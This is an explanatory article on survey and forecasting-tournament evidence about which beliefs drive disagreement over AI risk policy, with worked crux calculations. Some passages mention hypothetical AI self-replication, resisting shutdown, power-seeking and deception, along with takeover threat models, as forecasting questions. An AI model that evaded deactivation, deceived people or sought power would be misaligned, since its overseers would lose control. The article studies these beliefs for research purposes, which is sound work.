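# Which Beliefs Predict Support for AI Risk Policies: Evidence from Surveys and Forecasting Tournaments

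## What it would take to show that a belief explains a policy position

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and about what governments should do. Someone who fears that AI systems will escape human control has a reason to want limits on the companies that build them, while people who find that fear far-fetched have a reason to resent the burden of those limits. But such fears match policy positions only loosely, and it is not obvious which belief explains the positions people take.

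Much of the recent argument is between two views. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades because organisations have to rebuild their routines before a new capability is of much use to them. They also think people can keep AI under control as a tool without drastic legislation. On the superintelligence view, AI may soon far exceed human abilities and slip out of human control. The forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* defend this view in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect AI to start improving itself in the next two to ten years, and doubt that safeguards suited to today's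 systems would hold against the systems that result.

The policies differ too. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm from any source. They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on models that anyone can download. The AI Futures Project defends rules for corporate developers and treaties under which the United States and China would both slow down. Yet its members count Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", because both sides support transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by members of both camps, extends that list.

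People commonly explain the remaining split as a disagreement over one of three questions: whether AI will have goals of its own, how soon very capable AI will arrive, or how well institutions will adapt. Asking the two camps does not settle which explanation is right, because they name different cruxes (questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger one). Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that self-improving AI is a crux for the other side but not for them. They think most of the obstacles to powerful AI are outside the software, so better software cannot remove them.

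### Turning the explanations into survey questions

A belief about AI goals is a view on whether AI systems will have goals of their own that conflict with what people want. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. One statement was "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". Another was that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems. The second measures this belief better because a system could have its own goals and still be harmless, while a drive toward control conflicts more or less by definition with what people want.

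Even so, the item doesn't measure beliefs about control. A person can expect AI to develop unwanted aims and also expect people to contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. A survey therefore also needs a question about control, such as Field's on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

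Timelines look easier to measure. A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, so the question needs to name a capability and ask for a date. Field's closest item is "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. This combines a forecast with a priority. Someone who expects AGI in three years would disagree with it, and so would someone who expects AGI in fifty years but thinks governments should prepare now. The AI Futures Project argues for this kind of early preparation.

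The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* uses a cleaner format. Respondents read descriptions of several possible states of AI in 2030 and gave the probability that each would match reality most closely. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. A survey could ask for the probability that AI will fit this description by the end of 2030. The question has to specify what AI can do rather than its impact, because on the normal-technology view the impact can come decades after the capability. Narayanan and Kapoor say their slow forecast does not depend on capabilities ceasing to improve.

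Institutional adaptation is how quickly and how well governments, companies and societies respond to the dangers of a new technology. In the survey for *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked experts how well regulators, courts and civic infrastructure will have kept pace with AI by 2035. The five possible answers range from "badly lagging" to "broadly keeping pace". The question is usable, but it partly measures how fast respondents expect AI to advance. A respondent who expects very fast progress will answer "lagging" even if they think courts adapt as quickly as they ever have. Specifying the speed of AI progress in the question ("suppose the rapid scenario comes true in 2030") would remove most of the problem.

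It is also unclear whether this belief should raise or lower support for AI risk policies. Slow institutions delay the response to a danger, which is a reason for more concern, but they also delay the adoption of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a large part of why its effects will be gradual. A person who thinks the government is incompetent may want it to act early, or may not want it to have new powers at all.

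### Risk estimates, policy support and policy forecasts

Researchers need to define the policy position as carefully as the beliefs that might explain it. A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a defined catastrophe by a stated date. Policy support is whether the person thinks a policy should be adopted, and a policy forecast is the probability they give to its adoption by some date.

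Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) measured policy support in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* by asking Americans whether they favour slowing AI development or banning certain kinds of advanced AI. CFR's survey includes a question that is purely a policy forecast: how likely is it that a binding treaty on frontier AI, with verification that goes beyond voluntary reporting, will be in force by 2035? An opponent of such a treaty and a supporter who is pessimistic about its chances could both answer "very unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same economists both kinds of question, and most of them supported a job-retraining programme that they thought had little chance of becoming law.

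Some items don't fit neatly into one category. Field asked when people *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible", and labelled the results "desired AGI timelines". These are preferences about pace, so they belong with policy support, though they name no particular policy. A reader who took them for forecasts would wrongly conclude that they show a link between when people expect AGI and their attitudes to safety.

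Most studies measure only one of these outcomes. A study may show convincingly that beliefs about AI goals explain who gives a high risk estimate without showing whether they also explain who wants a licence requirement.

### Association, regression and overlap

The simplest evidence that a belief matters is that people who hold it more strongly also tend to support the policy more strongly. The usual measure of this association is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 (a perfect inverse relation) through 0 to 1 (a perfect direct one). Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one answer that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Field used a correlation of 0.25 as the cut-off for linking beliefs in a network. That corresponds to about 6% of the variation, so even a real link can leave about 94% of the variation unexplained.

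A belief that correlates with policy support is a predictor of it. To compare several predictors, researchers use regression, which fits an equation such as:

support = a + b₁ × goals + b₂ × timeline + b₃ × adaptation + error

The coefficient b₁ is the expected difference in support between two people who are one point apart on the AI-goals question but give the same answers on timelines and adaptation. Bullock and colleagues use the same approach, with perceived risk, trust in government, trust in AI companies and trust in AI technology as separate predictors.

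Regression has trouble separating the effects of beliefs that tend to occur together. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the parts of a worldview as a "tight bundle" in which assumptions, vocabulary and predictions reinforce one another. Field found such clusters among experts. Those who saw future AI as a tool also tended to think that people could switch it off and that others overstated the risks. If nearly everyone who expects AI to have its own goals also expects it to arrive soon, few people in the data hold one belief without the other, and the estimates of each belief's separate effect depend on those few. If the two beliefs correlate at 0.8, the researcher needs 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8 times, as many respondents to estimate each coefficient as precisely as with unrelated beliefs. A sample of 111, the size of Field's, would then be about as precise as a sample of 40 in which the beliefs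 were unrelated.

Surveying more people makes the estimates more precise but doesn't solve the other problems. A third factor may produce both the belief and the policy position. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because they thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority. If distrust of state power also makes people doubt the risks, a regression that omits distrust will attribute some of its effect to doubt. Causation may also run in reverse, with a dislike of regulation leading people to estimate the risk as low. Adding the risk estimate to the equation can also hide a real cause. If a belief about AI goals raises the risk estimate, and the risk estimate raises support, b₁ may fall to nearly zero even though the belief increases support through the risk estimate.

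A belief that everybody holds cannot explain why they disagree, because it does not vary, so no regression is needed to rule it out. CFR summarised its experts as split over where AI is heading but "nearly unanimous that no one is steering". That judgement may help to explain why support for a policy is high across the whole group, but it cannot explain why some of the experts support the policy and others oppose it.

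### How a gap in risk estimates becomes a gap in policy, or doesn't

Suppose a person backs a policy whenever its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost of the policy

Two hypothetical people agree on everything except the probability of catastrophe, which one puts at 20% and the other at 0.5%, a forty-fold difference. Both think the loss would be 10,000 units. The policies and figures below are invented for illustration.

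| Policy | Share of risk removed | Cost | Benefit at 20% | Benefit at 0.5% | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 2% | 0.5 | 40 | 1 | Both |
| Licences for the most capable models | 30% | 100 | 600 | 15 | Only the person at 20% |
| Halting development for decades | 60% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 30 | Neither |

A policy's break-even probability is its cost divided by the product of the loss and the share of risk it removes. This is 0.25% for incident reporting, 3.3% for licences and 33% for the long halt. Two people disagree about a policy only when its break-even probability lies between their risk estimates. Researchers would therefore conclude that risk estimates have no bearing on policy support if they asked only about incident reporting, but that they fully determine it if they asked only about licences. The beliefs that predict support may differ by policy, and an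 index that averages several policies can hide those differences.

The example also shows why persuasion can seem to fail. If the person at 0.5% moves to 3%, a sixfold increase, none of their three positions changes, but if they then move to 4%, they start to support licences.

Two people can also share a risk estimate and disagree about a policy. If both put the risk at 20% but one thinks licences would *increase* that risk by 5%, the benefit for that person is −100 before any cost, and a higher risk estimate would make it more negative. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about nonproliferation in general, saying that it concentrates the market, creates single points of failure and draws attention away from sturdier defences. Beliefs about institutional adaptation could matter most through this estimate of a policy's effect. Beliefs about AI goals enter the formula mainly through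 the probability of catastrophe, and so do beliefs about timelines, at least for a catastrophe by a fixed date. Beliefs about institutions affect that probability too, but they also affect how much of the risk someone expects a policy to remove once officials have to run it. They could therefore explain policy positions even in a group whose risk estimates they do not explain.

People also differ in how they weigh a policy's downsides. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. They require stronger justification for more extraordinary measures. Someone who cares less about the liberty of AI companies would see the same law's downsides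 as smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using the formula at all. They argue that estimates of AI risk have neither a reference class of similar past events nor a precise model behind them, that policies' effects are uncertain even in direction, and that nobody knows how much weight to give a breach of liberal principle. They prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of nuclear war are also matters of judgement, and that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. The formula is useful here whoever is right, since it only shows what a risk estimate can and cannot imply. But if only one camp multiplies probabilities by losses, risk estimates should predict policy support better in that camp, and a study that pools the two will understate the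 relationship there and overstate it in the other.

### What different kinds of study can show

An adversarial collaboration is a study that people with opposing views conduct together to find out why they disagree. One from 2023 brought together forecasters who were skeptical of AI risk and forecasters who were concerned about it. Its strength is its use of conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. These forecasts show how much an event would change a person's risk estimate, but by themselves they don't show whether it would also change which policies the person supports.

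Forecasting panels can separate beliefs that ordinary surveys combine. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the working paper behind the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) measured how much of experts' disagreement about the economy comes from how fast they expect AI to progress and how much comes from the effects they expect highly capable AI to have. Researchers could do the same for disagreement about catastrophe.

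Surveys of researchers, specialists and the public reach more people than forecasting tournaments and more often include policy questions. But a single survey yields only associations, which leaves it unclear which of several overlapping beliefs matters and whether the belief led to the policy position or the reverse. Experiments provide better evidence of cause. Field, for instance, randomly assigned respondents one of four texts and measured their beliefs before and after. If a text about AI goals shifts support for a policy, the text caused the shift, but perhaps not through the belief the researcher had in mind. A vivid passage can also change how soon readers expect the danger or how much they trust the companies.

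Interviews, joint articles and signed statements record the reasons people give. They can show that a combination of beliefs and policy positions is possible, as when people with very different forecasts sign the same proposal, but not how common it is, because the signatories are self-selected.

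## How much a near-term event would change minds

In 2023, 11 skeptics and 11 concerned forecasters debated AI risk for two months in an adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They ended nearly as far apart as they began, with median estimates of about 0.1% and 20% for an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) caused by AI before 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examined which events would change the participants' minds. The researchers and participants proposed about 250 events and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one about what happens by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their risk estimate if the answer were yes. The researchers then calculated what each person's risk estimate would have to be after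 a "no".

### Two measures of a crux

Value of information is how far an answer is expected to move one person's risk estimate. It starts from a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Call the catastrophe U and a "yes" answer C. Then:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if yes), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if no), P(U))

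An event that would terrify someone scores low if that person thinks it almost certainly won't happen. The score uses logarithms to reflect proportional changes, because Rosenberg and colleagues think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

Value of discrimination is how far an answer is expected to close the gap between two people. The gap G adds the divergence in both directions, D(p, q) + D(q, p), which simplifies to (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q), where the odds of p are p/(1 − p). Then:

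value of discrimination = G now − [w × G if yes + (1 − w) × G if no]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a "yes". It is the square root of the product of their odds, converted back to a probability. If the formula that uses w gives a positive value, the two people should end up closer together, and if it gives a negative value, further apart. With base-10 logarithms, these formulas reproduce Rosenberg and colleagues' worked examples.

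This example uses invented numbers. The question is whether an evaluator will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and resist shutdown.

| Invented forecasts | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 20% | 0.2% |
| Probability of "yes" | 30% | 10% |
| Risk estimate if yes | 34% | 1.1% |
| Risk estimate if no | 14% | 0.1% |

For the concerned forecaster, a "yes" has a value of 0.34 × log(0.34/0.20) + 0.66 × log(0.66/0.80) = 0.0232, and the same calculation for a "no" gives 0.0053. Weighting these by the probability of each answer gives a value of information of 0.3 × 0.0232 + 0.7 × 0.0053 = 0.0107. For the skeptic, the value of information is 0.1 × 0.00425 + 0.9 × 0.000133 = 0.000545, about one-twentieth of the concerned forecaster's.

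That comparison is unfair to the skeptic, who is already so sure of the outcome that they have little left to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore divide each value by what the person would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The question then provides 4.9% of the maximum value for the concerned forecaster and 8.7% for the skeptic.

The gap between the two is now 0.198 × 2.096 = 0.415. It would be 0.548 after a "yes" and 0.307 after a "no". The weight on "yes", w, is 17.9%, so the expected gap is 0.350. The value of discrimination is the expected reduction in the gap, which is 0.065, or 16% of the current gap.

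In another example, the question is whether respected alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, will halve their own risk estimates by 2030. The skeptic gives this a 5% chance and would keep their risk estimate at 0.2% either way. Every ratio in the formula is then 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the value of information is 0. The concerned forecaster gives the event a 20% chance and would lower their risk estimate to 8% if it happened or raise it to 23% if it didn't. The value of discrimination is −0.043, so the expected gap between the two forecasters grows by about 10%. If neither would update, the value of discrimination would be zero.

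A coherent forecaster expects their forecast to stay the same on average after learning the answer. The concerned forecaster starts at 20%, and 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% is also 20%. In the evaluator example, the expected gap in percentage points shrinks only because the skeptic thinks "yes" is less likely, which puts more weight on "no", the answer that would reassure the concerned forecaster. If both had given "yes" the same probability, the expected gap in points would not have changed.

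### Which questions ranked highest

The table gives median results for some of the 2030 questions. The figures in a row can come from different people. Some questions mention superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Event by 2030 | Value to concerned group (% of maximum) | Value to skeptics (% of maximum) | Expected narrowing of the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant |
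|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 2.04% | 0% | 2.11% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| Evaluator finds dangerous capabilities | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
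| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% | 2.01% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 0.48% | 0% | −1.01% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |

The evaluator question had the most potential to narrow disagreement. It resolves "yes" only if METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". One of two versions of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The runner-up was best for seven.

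In the median pair, a skeptic (alias Blake) put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant (alias Yael) put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Blake thought a "yes" was 15% likely, and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely. The gap would widen to about 30 points after a "yes" and narrow to about 19 after a "no". Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, 1.2 less than now. That figure matches the result of applying the 5.35% narrowing on the logarithmic scale to the original gap, while a weighted average of the two outcomes gives a fall of about 1.0 point. Either way, most of the disagreement would remain, and the expected convergence comes mainly from Yael worrying less after a "no".

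People also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, but one would lower theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system able to do all this and willing to reveal it to testers would probably be on our side.

For both groups, the most informative 2030 question was whether people who think like them would change their minds. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk to 1% if superforecasters raised theirs to 5% or more, while the median concerned participant would drop to 6% if alignment researchers halved their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took such a change as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, which is more plausible than simple deference. But seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their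 estimates at all, so skeptics would see almost no evidence in an event that the concerned group would find persuasive.

After that, the concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technology, election interference by an AI acting on its own, and power-seeking. Skeptics had argued that killing everyone is hard and that AI systems have shown little sign of aiming to do so, and their questions fit that view.

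### Goals against timelines

Signs of fast AI progress were mostly poor cruxes, which suggests that timelines were not the main source of disagreement. Bug-free code from AI would not have changed the mind of the median skeptic, who already thought it 70% likely. AI-written review articles, AI-written hit apps and faster American growth would not have changed the mind of the median member of either group. The better cruxes tended to concern AI escaping human control, which suggests that beliefs about AI goals were a more important source of disagreement.

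The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The evaluator question combines a capability with a behaviour, and one concerned participant added 10 points to their risk estimate because a "yes" would mean shorter timelines. Two measures of progress also brought the groups closer: a robot able to assemble a complicated model car (2.81%) and a hundredfold drop, within a month, in the computing power needed to match the best AI performance in some field (1.43%). Participants tended to see the drop in computing power as a sign that AI could improve itself.

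A badly designed question can also make a good crux hard to detect. One question about AI goals was whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models adopting subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any aim. It had no value for the median member of either group. One participant thought such examples were too easy to produce, and another couldn't tell what would count as one.

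Answers to the one question with a later deadline suggest that the arrival of very powerful AI would settle the disagreement about timelines but start another about what it meant for risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Every concerned participant's forecast was higher than every skeptic's. Yet ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their risk estimate, eight said it would lower it and four said neither. Some saw that growth as proof that AI had become powerful, others as proof that people could control it.

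These results provide little evidence about institutional adaptation and no direct evidence about policy support. Participants did forecast whether the United States would adopt at least four of 12 AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. The concerned median was 65% and the skeptical median 15%, but participants could expect adoption without supporting it. Their estimates of risk if the policies were adopted don't show what they thought of the policies either, since adoption might itself be a sign that AI had become alarming. When participants spent an hour on a version requiring five of the 12 policies, the concerned median was 36% and the skeptical median 50%. The skeptics' median more than tripled for what looks like a harder condition, which suggests the ten-minute answers were rough.

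### Better questions, and a test of acceleration

The participants may simply not have found the best questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that tested a more systematic search. A conditional tree is a branching diagram of events with a revised risk estimate for each branch. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of AI-related extinction risk, wrote 75 questions from the answers, and had eight superforecasters rate them. They then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

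Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). The most informative question, at 6.34% of the maximum, was about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual. The second, at 3.55%, was about AI systems restricting many people's money, movement, votes or access to services. The most informative platform question reached 0.28%. These figures are means, which a few people who would change their minds a lot can pull up, so they aren't comparable with the medians above.

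This ranking complicates the case against economic indicators, because revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, came third at 1.68%. Otherwise the pattern looks similar to earlier results, with superforecasters focusing on concrete harms and experts more interested in advanced capabilities and alignment. But because all the experts were highly concerned and all the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, McCaslin and colleagues cannot tell whether training or prior belief explains the difference.

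The pilot that METR ran with the institute in August 2025 comes closer to isolating timelines. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. This meant that "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms, would have to grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

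| Median forecast in the METR pilot | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

Evidence about month-long projects would remove most of the disagreement about acceleration, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their minds. AI beating humans at day-long research tasks would reduce the disagreement much less, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

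The extreme events included world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For these events, the gap between the groups remained even when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, but a proportional increase adds few percentage points to a forecast near zero. If both groups doubled their estimates, for example, 18% would become 36% and 0.5% would become 1%, widening the gap from 17.5 to 35 percentage points.

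Experts generally reasoned that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it would mean AGI, and doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention. So even if the two groups agreed about the speed of research, they would still disagree widely about its effects on the world, including how people would respond. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates were orders of magnitude apart. METR calls the results only suggestive.

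### Forecasting one's own change of mind

These numbers are small partly because of how probability works. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, or more than a 0.5% chance to one that would raise it to 20%. If a likely event could bring the two groups together, they would already disagree less. A 5% narrowing therefore doesn't show that evidence hardly matters, because an unlikely event could still change estimates a great deal. For example, the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold if the evaluator found dangerous capabilities.

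The effects of the events in different questions also can't be added together. AI is more likely to write and deploy better AI without permission if an evaluator finds such capabilities, so the second event would add less than it would alone. Several surprises together might also alarm people more than the sum of their separate effects. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts conditional on combinations of events, so the joint effect is unknown.

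More seriously, people may not know how they would react. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would change their risk estimates only a little. Yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project, one from 60% to 30%, and cited the growing response from governments and the public. Predictions also changed when participants had more time to think. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant expected their risk estimate to be 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. When the researchers set aside an hour for the same question, the median answer was 17%, below where the group had started.

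Each question that resolves is a chance to check such predictions. For example, participants estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving a famous mathematical problem (the Collatz conjecture, or one of the Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems that were unsolved in 2023). The question resolves "yes" only if a panel agrees that AI supplied the key pieces. The median estimate was 10% among concerned participants and 20% among skeptics.

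Participants expected a "yes" to barely change their minds. The median skeptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no", and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried after a "yes". Asking the same 22 people for their risk estimates again after a question resolves would show whether these predictions were right.

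## Whether shorter timelines go with higher risk estimates

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated the chances of catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. It was meant to bring forecasters' views closer together but failed, as did the smaller adversarial collaboration that followed in 2023. Participants also forecast how fast AI would improve, so the tournament is a first test of whether people who expect advanced AI sooner give higher risk estimates.

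The participants were experts and superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, and then in mixed teams. Most spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The institute offered money for accuracy and prizes for good written arguments. Because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay for it, the institute used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) gave slow feedback as one reason they thought ordinary tournaments were poorly suited to the subject.

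The medians below come from two pieces by the researcher Rose Hadshar, a write-up of the AI risk forecasts with the institute and its companion, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Median forecast in 2022 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
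| Year of the first "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 46% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that can pass for human in a demanding two-hour Turing test and meets three other standards. The group with shorter timelines had higher risk estimates. However, this compares only two groups, and only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI.

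In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to the topic.

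### How much of the gap comes from timelines

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered another survey. They estimated the chance of AGI by 2070 and the chance of human extinction if AGI arrived. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The respondents gave the same two estimates for "transformative AI", meaning that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year.

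| Median forecast after the tournament | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Growth above 15% by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | 3.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if such growth occurs by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough estimate of the extinction risk that depends on AGI arriving by 2070, which is 0.13% for superforecasters and 1.2% for experts. Different timelines contribute a factor of 1.5 to this ninefold gap, and different views about what AGI would do contribute a factor of 6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, timelines account for about a fifth of the gap. The same calculation for 15% growth gives a twelvefold gap, with timelines accounting for slightly more than half.

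A fifth to a half is a wide range, and products of medians are only approximations, but the gap remains under both definitions. Even when superforecasters assume that AGI will arrive, they put the risk at a sixth of the experts' figure.

The definitions matter this much partly because people answer timeline questions unreliably. The median AI expert gave a 15% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only a 5% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Answers like these add noise, which makes the correlation between timelines and risk estimates look weaker than it is.

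Comparisons among individuals also suggest that timelines explain only a limited part of the difference in risk estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. A reader of the institute's announcement quoted a similar finding, that the most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If the most worried participants had simply expected everything to happen sooner, their near-term forecasts should have partly reflected this, though perhaps not if they expected a sudden acceleration later.

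The institute also found that people who gave high estimates of AI risk tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. Expecting AGI soon could explain some of this, since AI might help people make weapons. A simpler explanation would be that these people see the world as fragile in general, or that they tend to choose larger numbers.

Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues think this makes sense if participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, since their forecasts about 2100 couldn't be proved wrong soon. Some participants blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply.

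The teams' written arguments show that timelines were at least part of the dispute. Hadshar lists two core questions: whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. Those who doubted the second said that the logistics would be extremely hard and that people would defend themselves. The teams also argued about AI goals, such as whether a system would try to prevent its own shutdown, but Hadshar lists these arguments as important rather than core.

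### Whether the better forecasters were more worried

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Both the AI experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

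The group with the lower risk estimates was also more wrong about AI progress. But when the institute compared individuals' accuracy on short-run questions with their long-run risk estimates, the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. These results therefore don't establish that the group was wrong about the risk for the same reason it was wrong about progress.

That is weaker evidence against a link than it sounds, because the accuracy scores also cover topics such as nuclear weapons and green technology. Forecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and carbon capture to grow far more than it did, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters on both. Someone who expects all technology to advance quickly would therefore gain points on AI and lose them on green technology. A score based only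 on the AI questions would better test whether people who foresaw rapid progress were also more worried, although it would rest on only four related results.

Forecasters who gave lower risk estimates tended to do better on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median extinction risk of 0.24% by 2100, against 3% for all AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts together a lot, which may explain their advantage.

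### A panel that answers every month

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and will run through 2028. It has more than 300 experts (including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They receive a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly every month. Experts' professions explain little about their forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce.

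Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. A typical panel member considers several timelines possible, so their risk estimate has to average over them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, giving separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

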